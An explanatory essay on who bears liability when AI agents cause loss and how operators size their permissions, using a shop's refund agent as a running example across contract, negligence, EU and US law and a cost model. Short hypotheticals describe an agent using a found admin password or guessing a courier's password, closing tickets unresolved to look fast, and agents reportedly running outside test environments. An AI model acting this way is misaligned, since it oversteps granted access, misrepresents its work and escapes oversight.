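# Responsibility for AI agents and how much authority to grant them

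## What are an operator, an agent's permissions and its authority?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through tools, accounts or other programs. A chatbot might draft a reply to an unhappy customer for a person to act on, while an agent can look up the order, decide to give a refund and send the payment. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes business uses with little human involvement, including managing a whole sales pipeline and interviewing customers for feedback.

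An AI agent can do damage by paying the wrong person, deleting records that somebody needed, or sending one customer's address to another. How much damage it can do depends largely on what the organisation using it has let it access, and that organisation usually has to answer for the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, treats access and responsibility together, because delegating a task means assigning authority and responsibility along with the work, which raises the question of accountability for the outcome. An agent owns nothing and cannot pay damages, so a person or a company always bears the loss.

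### The parties and what they control

Suppose an online shop that sells kitchen goods takes 20,000 orders a month, at an average of $60 each, and uses an agent to handle complaints. The agent reads orders and issues refunds.

The *developer* is the company that builds the model or the agent product. It shapes the model's default behaviour and decides which tools the product can connect to and which settings a buyer can change. The *operator*, here the shop, is the organisation that puts the agent to work, gives it access and sets its tasks. It creates the agent's account in the order system, chooses what that account can do, and decides whether a person must review a refund before the money is sent. One company can fill both roles, as when a developer uses its own agents in its business.

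An employee of the shop starts the agent, perhaps by assigning it a complaint. She words the task and can usually stop the run, but someone else in the company manages the order system's settings. She can still widen the agent's access by letting it work under her own login. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines a *principal* as the entity that receives authorisations, and thus as the unit of accountability in a computer system. An agent using the employee's login is not a separate principal, so the system's records will show that she issued the refund.

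The affected *third party* may be the customer, the cardholder, or a stranger who never dealt with the shop. The third party sets none of the agent's permissions, but a customer controls part of the agent's input because she writes the complaint.

European law uses different terms. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a *deployer* as a body "using an AI system under its authority" and a *provider* as one that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act also uses "operator", but as a broader term, and the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, lists both providers and deployers under it. Operator is also the name of OpenAI's first agent, released in January 2025. For working out who pays, the useful meaning of "operator" is the organisation that runs the agent.

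### Task, permission and authority

The employee hands the agent a ticket from a customer who writes that her $60 kettle arrived broken. The agent's *task* is to settle the complaint under the shop's refund policy. The task leaves most of the limits unstated, including that the agent should leave other customers' orders alone. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. That instruction also leaves open which platforms the agent may use, whether it may bring in other agents or people, and how often it should check back with the user.

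A *permission* is an operation that a computer system will accept from the agent. Suppose the agent's account can read, add notes to and refund any order, and can send messages to colleagues. The order system checks the account but not the ticket, so it will pay a well-formed refund for an order that has nothing to do with the ticket. The power to refund the month's other 19,999 orders is an *excess permission*, one that the agent holds but does not need for its current task. It is also a *standing permission* if it stays in force between tickets until someone removes it.

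*Authority* is everything the agent can bring about, through its own permissions and through people or programs that act on its requests. For example, when the agent writes to the warehouse, a worker there posts a replacement kettle, and a clerk in accounts pays out goodwill money based on the agent's summary. A nightly script blocks any customer whose order notes contain the word "fraud", so an agent that can write notes can shut a customer out of her account, although nobody gave it permission to block accounts.

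The distinction between permission and authority comes from computer security. In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro explained it with two programs named Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read a system file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission, and Alice is acting as his proxy. Bob's authority depends both on the permissions (Alice can read the file and talk to Bob) and on what Alice does with hers.

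Because an agent's authority depends partly on how other people and programs behave, it can grow while the agent's permissions stay the same. Alan Karp made this point on a computer-security mailing list in August 2026, in reply to *Permity* (Nicol, 2026), which had proposed a new word to cover both permission and authority. In the shop, the accounts clerk looks at the customer's photograph of the damage before he pays. Then the company replaces him with a script that pays whatever the agent's summary recommends. The agent's permissions haven't changed, but it can now move money that it could previously only ask for.

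The people who talk to the agent also have authority through it. In Karp's example, a visitor to a website has no permission to read the file that holds the home page, but the web server reads it and shows her the contents. Similarly, a customer has no account in the shop's payment system, but if she can persuade the refund agent to pay, she has the authority to obtain a refund. Security engineers call a program a *confused deputy* when someone else induces it to misuse its permissions. Mark Miller, in the same discussion, classed this as one of many faults that give a participant more authority than anyone intended.

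Knowing an agent's authority exactly would require predicting what every clerk and script will do with a request, so Miller and Shapiro settle for bounds. An analyst who knows only the permissions and the lines of communication can conclude either that an effect is impossible or that it may be possible. Knowing how the intermediaries behave tightens the bound. If the clerk really does reject every claim without a photograph, the analyst can rule out some payments that had seemed possible.

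### Five dimensions of scope

The shop can make the same refund agent narrow or wide in five respects.

| Dimension | Narrow grant | Wide grant |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Read the order and refund it | Also cancel orders, change delivery addresses and edit customer accounts |
| Data | The one order on the ticket | Every order in the system |
| Amount | The $60 that the customer paid | Any sum, any number of times |
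| Duration | Until the ticket closes | Until someone removes the permission |
| Approval | A person confirms each refund | The payment goes out at once |

Operations that nobody can undo deserve the most caution. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which is reversible, with sending one, deleting a database or executing a trade. A refund falls in between, because the shop can ask for the money back but may not get it. On the second dimension, even an agent that can only read may do harm, because it may repeat what it reads to the wrong person. The amount covers records and messages as well as money.

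Widening an agent's authority along several dimensions multiplies the possible loss. Under the narrow grant, the most the agent can wrongly refund on the kettle ticket is $60. If it can refund any of the month's orders at the price paid, without approval, the possible loss rises to 20,000 × $60, or $1.2 million. A cap of $50 on each refund barely helps, because the agent can still make 20,000 payments, totaling up to $1 million. A cap of $2,000 on each day's total limits the loss far more. If somebody notices the fault after three days, the shop has lost at most $6,000.

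Duration matters because if a permission outlasts its ticket, the agent could misuse it by mistake, or an intruder who takes over the agent could use it, when nobody is attending to the work that justified it. An *approval step* requires the agent to stop until a person or another program allows the next action. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word *prescript* for something close to this, a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which makes room for human judgment about whether the access is necessary. That judgment narrows the agent's authority, but a clerk who confirms 300 refunds an hour has only twelve seconds for each and may be adding very little of it.

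### Least privilege, and why agents strain it

Saltzer and Schroeder also gave the classic rule for setting permissions, the principle of *least privilege*. Every program and every user, they wrote, "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The rule applies whether or not the program is trustworthy. Their main reason for it was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of ways in which privileged programs can interact, which makes unintended uses less likely and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone investigates a misuse.

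Miller and Shapiro point out that "privilege" could mean permission or authority here, and that the difference is enormous. People usually take it to mean permissions, which an administrator can list and remove. On that reading, a user or program should hold only the permissions its job requires. If writing notes is part of the agent's job, the shop could fully meet this requirement and still have an agent that can block customers' accounts.

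The way a program receives a task also determines the minimum permissions it needs. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy one file into another. `cp` receives two file names and opens the files itself, so it needs access to any file that the user might name. `cat` receives two files that the user's command shell has already opened, and could do the job with access to nothing else. A refund agent resembles `cp` if it gets an order number and a login to the whole order system, and `cat` if it gets a pass that opens only the kettle order.

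This rule is harder to apply to agents. Granting the least that a job requires means knowing beforehand what the job requires, but an agent chooses its own steps. The kettle ticket may need only the order record, or it may also need a courier's report and an earlier complaint from the same address. Agents also combine permissions. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that each permission in a chain may look harmless while the whole chain is dangerous, and that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access. He therefore proposes that security staff map which agents can influence which others, as well as checking permissions one by one. Such a map would show where authority could accumulate, but not whether any agent has used those connections. Kolt doubts that conventional monitoring and enforcement will work on agents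 that operate at unprecedented speed and scale. An employee who misreads the refund policy might pay thirty customers wrongly in a morning, whereas an agent with the same misreading and enough access could process the month's orders before anyone opens a report.

In May 2026 six cyber-security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). It sorts the security risks of agents into five groups, beginning with privilege and ending with accountability. CISA (2026), the American cyber-security agency, links both to agents' autonomy and their connections with other systems. It warns of privilege escalation, in which an agent or intruder gains more access than anyone granted, and of gaps in accountability.

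### The one who pays also decides

When the agent refunds orders it should not, the shop suffers an *own loss*. When the agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, the customer suffers a *third-party loss*, though a court or a contract may make the shop pay some of it. The *share borne*, written *s*, is the fraction of third-party loss that the operator ends up paying. If customers lose $10,000 and the shop pays them $4,000, *s* is 0.4. This fraction depends partly on the legal rule. Under *negligence*, the shop is liable for loss it caused by failing to take reasonable care, and under *strict liability*, it is liable whether or not it took care. The shop has to weigh these losses against the *cost of narrowing*, written *c*, which is the yearly cost of setting and maintaining tighter permissions. It includes the work those permissions block, such as a complaint that waits until Monday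 because the agent could not open the order.

So the shop pays all of its own loss and some share of its customers', and it also decides what the agent can do. Many operators give their agents broad, standing access, although one would expect an organisation in that position to grant little. Programs were given more authority than they needed before agents existed. Miller and Shapiro complained that a game of Solitaire, which needs a window, the player's clicks and perhaps one file for a saved game, ran on ordinary computers with all of the player's authority and could search her email. The player had little say, since the operating systems of the day ran programs that way. An operator that connects an agent to its order system can limit the agent's permissions, but often leaves them broad.

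## Who answers in law when an agent causes loss?

An AI agent has no legal personality, so a customer who loses money because of a shop's refund agent has to claim against a person or a company. She will usually start with the shop, since she dealt with it and knows where to find it. Her chances depend largely on whether she has to prove that somebody was careless, which varies with the type of claim.

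Few such claims have reached a court. For England and Wales, the fullest guide to how judges would probably treat one is the *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, published on 7 July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. The taskforce is a group of lawyers supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior judge (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. It does not bind the courts, although English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts (Legal IT Insider, *AI liability clarified*).

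### Contract

A company that breaks a contract normally has to pay for the resulting loss even if it took every care, so a contract claim is the customer's easiest way to recover the loss. But the customer first has to show that a promise written by a program counts as the company's promise.

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law of 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, defines an *electronic agent* as a program that starts an action or responds to a message without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, such a program can form a contract with a person or another program, even if nobody at the company using it knew of the terms. The contract binds that company, and the drafters regarded the program as its tool. They had simple ordering systems in mind, but their commentary anticipated programs that would act autonomously and left courts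 free to interpret the definition to account for them.

Suppose the refund agent offers the customer with the broken kettle both $60 and a replacement if she drops her complaint, and she accepts. The shop's policy allows only one or the other. The shop probably owes her both, because she gave up her complaint in return and had no reason to know the policy. If the agent had offered her $60,000, the shop could argue that she must have known the offer was a mistake.

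Under section 10 of the Act, a customer who types 12 instead of 1 when ordering kettles can cancel if the shop's system gave her no chance to correct the error, provided that she reports it promptly, returns the goods and has not benefited from them. The Act gives the shop no matching right to cancel when its own agent makes an error, so the shop must rely on the general law of mistake.

English law reaches much the same result without a special statute. The taskforce concluded that contracts about AI pose "no special difficulty", according to *AI and liability* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya's account of the final statement. The terms on which the shop bought the agent determine whether it can recover any of its loss from the vendor.

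### Misstatement and the Air Canada case

A company can also be liable for what its software tells people. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought the flights, applied within the week and spent months asking for the refund. An airline representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay.

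Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims and decided the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt therefore had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and had carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found that the airline owed Moffatt this duty because they had an ordinary relationship of seller and consumer.

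Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all of it. The correct page didn't help the airline, because customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff but never produced them. Rivers ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

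This was a small-claims decision, and other courts need not follow it. It also gives operators little idea of how much care would have been enough. Air Canada supplied no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers had no testing or monitoring to assess when he found that the airline had not taken reasonable care. A company with good records of its testing and monitoring might have a better chance of showing that it had.

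Suppose the shop's agent tells a customer that she has 90 days to return a kettle when the policy allows 30, and she waits until day 60. On Rivers's approach, the shop should compensate her for her loss. Tighter permissions in the order system would not have prevented that loss, because the agent caused it just by writing to her.

### Negligence

Someone who has no contract with the shop will usually have to sue in negligence. She must show that the shop owed her a duty of care, that it fell short of what a reasonable operator would have done, and that this caused her loss. The taskforce saw "no conceptual reason" why courts could not apply these rules to AI, but added, in a passage the Law Gazette quotes, that nobody appeared to have done so yet.

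An agent cannot be negligent in law, so the claimant has to show that people were careless. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) gives the examples of choosing an unsuitable tool, testing it poorly and leaving it unsupervised. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent whether her cracked kettle is safe to use, the agent says it is, and she scalds her hand. The shop has a weak defence if it never tested the agent on safety questions, and a better one if it tested hundreds of them, sent the doubtful ones to a person and still missed this one.

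Sometimes the developer was careless too. Without a contract that moves the risk, negligence liability is more likely to fall on companies that build or deploy applications, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. The firm calls these companies a "squeezed middle" because they may be unable to recover from a model developer what they owe their own customers. Legal IT Insider reports the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms they could not have foreseen. But Pinsent Masons reports that the taskforce also thought a developer more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. A company that sells a refund agent designed to pay customers unattended can foresee wrong payments far more easily than one that only supplies the underlying model.

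Negligence law offers little help with many of the losses a refund agent causes. English and American courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. If the agent writes "fraud" in the wrong order notes and the nightly script blocks a café owner's account, she may lose a day's sales without any injury or damage to property. Her contract with the shop may give her a claim, but the people who wanted to eat at her café probably have none.

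A leaked address falls under separate rules in Europe. Under Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a person harmed by a breach of the regulation can claim compensation from the organisation that controls the data. The organisation avoids liability only if it proves it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The customer still has to prove the breach and her harm, but she does not have to show how the shop ran its testing.

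### Proving the cause

Ordinarily a negligence claimant must show that she would not have suffered the loss *but for* the defendant's carelessness. The inner workings of an AI model can make that hard to prove. The taskforce accepted this, but in its draft statement it compared the difficulty to those courts already handle in other fields.

Its final statement added a possible solution, which Mishcon de Reya explain. A court may accept proof that a party "materially contributed to the damage" when several parties each broke a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no one contribution was necessary or sufficient by itself. English courts already do this in some industrial-disease and clinical-negligence cases, and the taskforce saw no reason in principle to exclude AI. In the kettle case, the developer might have ignored its model's known tendency to reassure people, while the shop skipped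 its own tests. The customer might then win against either company without proving that its failure alone would have caused her injury. She would still have to prove that each company she sued had been careless.

A customer's own conduct can reduce her compensation. The taskforce gives the example of a driver who follows a route planned by AI despite knowing that it will expose him to serious hazards that another route would avoid. Similarly, a customer who saw boiling water leaking from her kettle but used the kettle anyway on the agent's advice would probably recover only part of her loss.

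### The difference between a clerk and an agent

An employer is *vicariously liable* for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and trained them. If a clerk carelessly tells the customer that her cracked kettle is safe, the shop has to pay. The customer doesn't need to show that management was at fault.

The taskforce concluded that this rule does not apply when an AI agent gives the same advice. Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's legal wrong, and the agent is not a person who can commit one. The shop can still be vicariously liable for a wrong committed by a human, as Mandagere (2026) explains to personal-injury lawyers in *You could be liable for not using AI*. If an employee connects the agent to the complaints inbox without testing it, the customer can rely on that employee's negligence. Otherwise she needs to find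 another human failing or another legal route.

Replacing a clerk with an agent can therefore reduce *s*, the share of other people's losses that the operator bears. Suppose ten customers suffer equal injuries from careless advice. If clerks gave the advice, the shop pays all ten and *s* is 1. If an agent gave it, and only four customers can prove that a person at the shop was careless, *s* falls to 0.4. It falls less where customers can claim under a contract, or where courts infer carelessness as readily as Rivers did.

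Some duties leave no such gap, because the organisation that owes them remains responsible for their performance no matter whom, or what, it uses to perform them. The law calls these duties *non-delegable*. Mishcon de Reya report two of the taskforce's examples: an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. The organisation is likely to be liable for harm covered by the duty, even if it was not negligent in using AI. It may be able to seek a contribution from the developer, according to Mills & Reeve, another law firm.

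If the shop let its agent direct warehouse work, and the agent told staff to stack pallets dangerously high, an injured worker could rely on the shop's duty as an employer. A customer with a complaint about a refund probably could not rely on any comparable duty. The shop might bear nearly all the loss caused by the warehouse agent and much less of the loss caused by the refund agent, though it had been equally careful with both.

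### American agency law

American law starts from a similar position. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law, defines agency as a relationship in which both sides consent that one will act for the other and under the other's control. Kolt quotes this definition in applying agency law to AI. Software does not meet the definition. The Restatement's commentary on section 1.04 treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, and an unanticipated malfunction has the same legal consequences as the failure of any other instrument. On this view, the shop's refund agent is legally a tool, as a forklift is.

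Comparing an AI agent to a forklift makes clear that the user is responsible, but it gives little guidance on what a careful user should do, because a forklift does not choose its own steps or send messages. Kolt proposes borrowing the rule in section 7.05 of the Restatement, which makes a principal liable for harm that results from its negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent.

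A court following Kolt would examine why the shop chose this product and what it did after the first wrong refunds. It could also examine the permissions the shop granted, since "otherwise controlling" is broad enough to include them. Ordinary negligence law could reach the same facts, so the proposal's main benefit is a more useful list of what to examine. The customer would still have to prove carelessness, and a careful shop would not be liable. Full vicarious liability would make even a careful shop liable, but only if courts or legislators stopped treating the program as an instrument.

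### Product liability and EU law

Product liability can let an injured person claim without proving carelessness, usually against the manufacturer of a defective product. The Law Gazette reports that Britain's strict-liability rules under the Consumer Protection Act do not apply to pure software, and American courts have not settled when a program counts as a product.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product. It will apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume the product defective if the manufacturer fails to comply. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and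 the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data that is not used professionally. The customer with the scalded hand could bring her claim against the company that made the refund agent, if the agent's advice showed that it was defective. A customer whose refund failed to arrive could not, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss, which is what most refund errors cause.

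The shop would not normally be the defendant, but an operator can become liable as a manufacturer if it *substantially modifies* a product outside the original manufacturer's control. Roughly, this means changing the product's purpose or performance in an unforeseen way that creates or increases a hazard. Rebuilding the refund agent to give electrical-safety advice might qualify, but switching on a permission that the vendor's own settings offer probably would not.

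The EU's AI Act directly regulates operators, which it calls deployers, and article 26 sets out their main duties for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system's operation, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety legislation.

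An agent that only handles kettle refunds is unlikely to be high-risk. If the shop used an agent to screen job applicants, article 26 would apply from the earlier date. Regulators can act against a company that breaks these duties, but the Act gives an injured person no right to claim damages. The EU also abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive, as Ashurst notes, so each member state's law still governs negligence claims.

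### Does a wide grant count as carelessness?

When an agent had more permissions than it needed, a claimant suing the operator for negligence has to show that a reasonable operator would have granted fewer and that the extra access contributed to her loss. No general rule makes the operator negligent just because the agent had them.

Suppose the shop's agent can read all 20,000 of the month's orders and sends one customer's address to another. If the agent had been able to open only the order on its ticket, it could not have disclosed anyone else's details. The excess permission contributed directly to the harm, and the shop would need to explain why it allowed it. If instead the agent gave bad safety advice to the customer on the ticket, its access to the other orders did not cause the resulting injury, though a lawyer might use that access to portray the shop as generally careless.

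A claimant who argues that a reasonable operator would have granted the agent less authority can find good support in the principle of least privilege and the cyber-security agencies' joint guidance of May 2026. A court can use such guidance as evidence of what a careful operator should have known, even if it does not treat the guidance as law. Mishcon de Reya expect guidance from professional bodies, such as the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, to influence how courts judge the use of AI in those professions.

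The shop could reply that most companies grant similar access. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but courts can find a whole trade careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeal court held tug owners responsible for failing to carry working radios, although few tugs had them. The shop would have a stronger argument if its order system could not limit access by ticket and the only alternative was to leave customers waiting for days, because a reasonable operator weighs the drawbacks of a restriction.

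In a passage that Mishcon de Reya quote, the taskforce warned that professionals also "could be liable for failing to use AI" where a competent colleague would have used it. This concerns whether to use AI at all, and a firm could use it with narrow permissions. But if a firm blocks its agent from records it needs, a client may complain about the work the agent missed.

The outcome will depend largely on what the operator can prove about its decisions. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, argues that companies facing American regulators will need records of who authorised a task, which permissions the agent held and what limits the company enforced. Such records would also help a careful shop defend itself against a customer's negligence claim, but they might count against a careless one by showing, for example, that an employee asked for narrower permissions and nobody replied.

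### When the agent exceeds its instructions

In contract law, an operator will rarely escape liability by arguing that it never told the agent to do what it did. If the operator is a shop, for example, a customer who accepts the agent's offer cannot see the shop's private instructions, and the electronic-agent rules do not require anyone at the shop to have approved the terms. In negligence, an instruction is one precaution among several. If the shop told the agent never to refund more than $60 but let the payment system accept refunds of any amount, it had evidently recognised the danger and relied on the agent to avoid it.

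In California, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added this rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46.

The bill's supporters wanted to bar this argument before any defendant won with it. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, found no defendant who had used it successfully and cited Air Canada as an example of one that had tried. The analysis repeats a press report that attributes the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but in the decision those words are Rivers's description of what the airline's argument amounted to.

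A defendant can still present other defences under the statute, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can argue that somebody else was at fault. Legislators made this clearer after the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. A plaintiff must still prove her case in the usual way. The shop cannot argue in its defence that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that no reasonable operator would have foreseen the agent's behaviour.

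Those two arguments can rest on the same facts, and courts will have to separate them. Suppose the agent, told to settle a complaint, finds an old administrator's password in the order notes and uses it to pay a refund from another customer's store credit. The shop may bring evidence that this was unprecedented and that it had searched the notes for passwords, which concerns what people at the shop knew and did. As reports of agents exceeding their instructions accumulate, operators will find it harder to claim surprise.

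Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also rejects the idea that an agent's autonomy should protect the company behind it. On 25 September 2026 he said in Austin that he would resist descriptions of agents as having "wills and desires of their own", according to Reuters' *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does so, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that in cases companies had described as beyond human control, audit trails had shown systems carrying out their instructions.

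Reuters took Ferguson to mean that developers who instruct agents would be liable. The recent incidents he was discussing arose largely in testing, where the developers ran their own agents and so were also the operators. In the shop's case, the shop gives the instructions, so his reasoning suggests that the shop would be liable. Zweifel-Keegan recalls that two years earlier, as a commissioner, Ferguson opposed penalising the maker of a writing tool for the fake reviews its users could generate. The two positions are consistent if the person who directs the tool is responsible.

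Ferguson's comparison works best when the agent does what somebody asked. It is less useful when the agent uses a harmful method that nobody chose, such as taking money from another customer's credit to settle a complaint. His remarks are not legally binding, but the FTC can use its existing powers to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The investigation reportedly covers agents operating outside their test environments.

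Hacking law may give an operator more protection. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that the hacking statutes are poorly suited to autonomous agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute, applies to a person who intentionally gains access without authorisation. If the refund agent guesses a password to a courier's system to read a delivery report, a prosecutor may struggle to show that anyone at the shop intended the access. The courier could still sue the shop in negligence over any damage, and would ask why a refund agent could reach the login page.

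## How much authority would an operator grant if it bore every loss?

An operator that paid for every loss its agent caused would limit the agent's authority, though usually not to the bare minimum. It would remove each permission that was likely to cost more in losses than it saved in work, and keep the rest. The law makes a shop that runs an agent pay for some of its customers' losses but not all of them, so the shop may grant the agent more authority than it would if it paid for everything.

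### A rule for removing a permission

Suppose the refund agent can open and refund every order, and the shop is considering a narrower grant that covers only the order on the ticket. The shop saves money by narrowing when

*d* × (*O* + *s* × *T*) > *c*

where *d* is the fall in the yearly probability of a serious loss, *O* and *T* are the own loss and third-party loss if it happens, and *s* and *c* are, as before, the share borne and the yearly cost of narrowing. The rule is a simplification, and the figures below are illustrations rather than estimates from a real business.

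An intruder who took over the agent could pay out $1 million in false refunds and copy the records of 20,000 customers, who would then lose an average of $200 each to fraud. So *O* is $1 million and *T* is $4 million. The shop's engineers estimate the chance of this at 3% a year with the wide grant and 1% with the narrow one, so *d* is 0.02. Narrowing the grant costs $40,000 a year, including the cost of delaying complaints while someone opens a second order for the agent.

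If the shop bears every loss, narrowing the grant saves it 0.02 × $5 million, or $100,000 a year on average, so it should narrow. If it bears only a tenth of its customers' losses, narrowing saves it 0.02 × $1.4 million, or $28,000. Keeping the wide grant then leaves the shop $12,000 a year better off than narrowing would, but its customers bear an extra $72,000 a year in expected losses.

| Share borne (*s*) | Yearly saving to the shop | If narrowing costs $40,000 | If narrowing costs $15,000 |
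|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | Narrow | Narrow |
| 0.4 | $52,000 | Narrow | Narrow |
| 0.25 | $40,000 | No difference | Narrow |
| 0.1 | $28,000 | Keep the wide grant | Narrow |
| 0 | $20,000 | Keep the wide grant | Narrow |

If narrowing the agent's authority costs $40,000, the shop does it only when *s*, its share of customers' losses, is above 0.25. A shop whose share fell from 1 to 0.4 because it replaced its clerks with an agent would still narrow the agent's authority. If narrowing costs $15,000, the shop's own expected loss of $20,000 is enough to justify it, regardless of who pays the customers.

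Economists have long made the same argument about computer security in general. In *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), the US Council of Economic Advisers warned that companies may rationally invest too little in security because some of the harm from attacks falls on others. A company can make this choice without misjudging the risk, so better information alone would not change it.

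The shop can apply the rule to one permission at a time. Suppose it bears every loss. If removing the agent's power to edit delivery addresses would save $15,000 a year and cost $1,000, the shop should remove it. Removing the agent's access to a customer's past orders might save $3,000 but cost $25,000, because the agent could no longer spot people who claim for a broken kettle every month. Most tickets don't need the past orders, so the access is an excess permission on those tickets, but a shop that bore every loss would still keep it.

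Some limits reduce the size of a loss without changing its probability. The $2,000 daily cap on refunds, which held the shop's own loss to $6,000, would cut its expected yearly loss from $30,000 to $180 if the chance of a loss is 3% a year. The cap does not protect the customers whose records the intruder copies, so a shop that bears little of their loss may adopt the cap and leave the records exposed.

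### Formal and real authority

The rule treats the agent as a source of losses that the operator must pay for. Economists who study delegation also ask what a manager gains by letting someone else decide. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. Both terms are about decisions, so they are narrower than "authority" in computer security.

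In their model, a manager employs a subordinate to find a project. Suppose the shop's owner employs a buyer to choose next year's kettles. Some ranges would lose a lot of money, so neither would choose one without knowing what it was worth. The owner's favourite range would earn her a profit of *B*. The buyer's favourite, perhaps from a supplier he enjoys visiting, would earn her only a fraction *α* of that. Both research the ranges. The owner finds out what they are all worth with probability *E*, and the buyer with probability *e*.

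If the owner keeps the final say, she picks her favourite when her research succeeds and otherwise accepts the buyer's proposal. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, she can expect

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*

If she gives the buyer the final say, he picks his favourite when his research succeeds and otherwise takes her suggestion. She can then expect

*e* × *α* × *B* + (1 − *e*) × *E* × *B*

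Suppose *B* is $100,000, *α* is 0.8, *E* is 0.3 and *e* is 0.5. The owner expects $58,000 if she keeps the final say, and $55,000 if she gives it to the buyer and nobody's effort changes. But the buyer has more reason to do the research once she can no longer overrule him, and if that raises *e* to 0.7, she expects $65,000. This is the main trade-off in Aghion and Tirole's paper, where the manager gives up control in return for more initiative.

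An AI agent does not investigate a complaint any harder when its decision will be final, so the model's main reason for giving a person formal authority does not apply to it. If *e* stays at 0.5, the owner gains nothing by giving away the final say and loses $3,000, which is the $20,000 difference between the two favourites multiplied by the 15% chance that both parties know what the ranges are worth.

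The operator still loses some control when it delegates to an AI agent, even though the agent has no favourite supplier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that such an agent has no interests of its own but gives two other reasons why its choices differ from what the operator wants. The operator cannot write down its objective completely, so an agent told to resolve tickets quickly may close them unresolved. The agent also acts on material that the operator never sees and would have rejected, such as a vendor's web page. Both keep *α* below 1. The shop also cannot correct the problem with a bonus, as it might with the buyer. Kolt includes incentive design among the usual remedies that may not work on AI agents.

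Checking takes time, so the operator still has a good reason to let the agent act alone. Aghion and Tirole consider a manager who can investigate a proposal only after receiving it, while the product's useful life runs down. The shorter that life, the sooner she stops checking and approves. A customer waiting for $60 puts similar pressure on the shop, and in the rule above, *c* includes her wait.

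A manager with too many proposals to check will approve most of them, so her subordinate gains real authority while she keeps formal authority. An approval step can fail in the same way. The clerk has the right to refuse a refund, but if he knows only what is in the agent's summary, the agent in effect decides. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this argument to AI systems that choose which options a manager sees and how to present the trade-offs. In the rule, an approval step that nobody has time to perform properly adds to *c* and has little effect on *d*.

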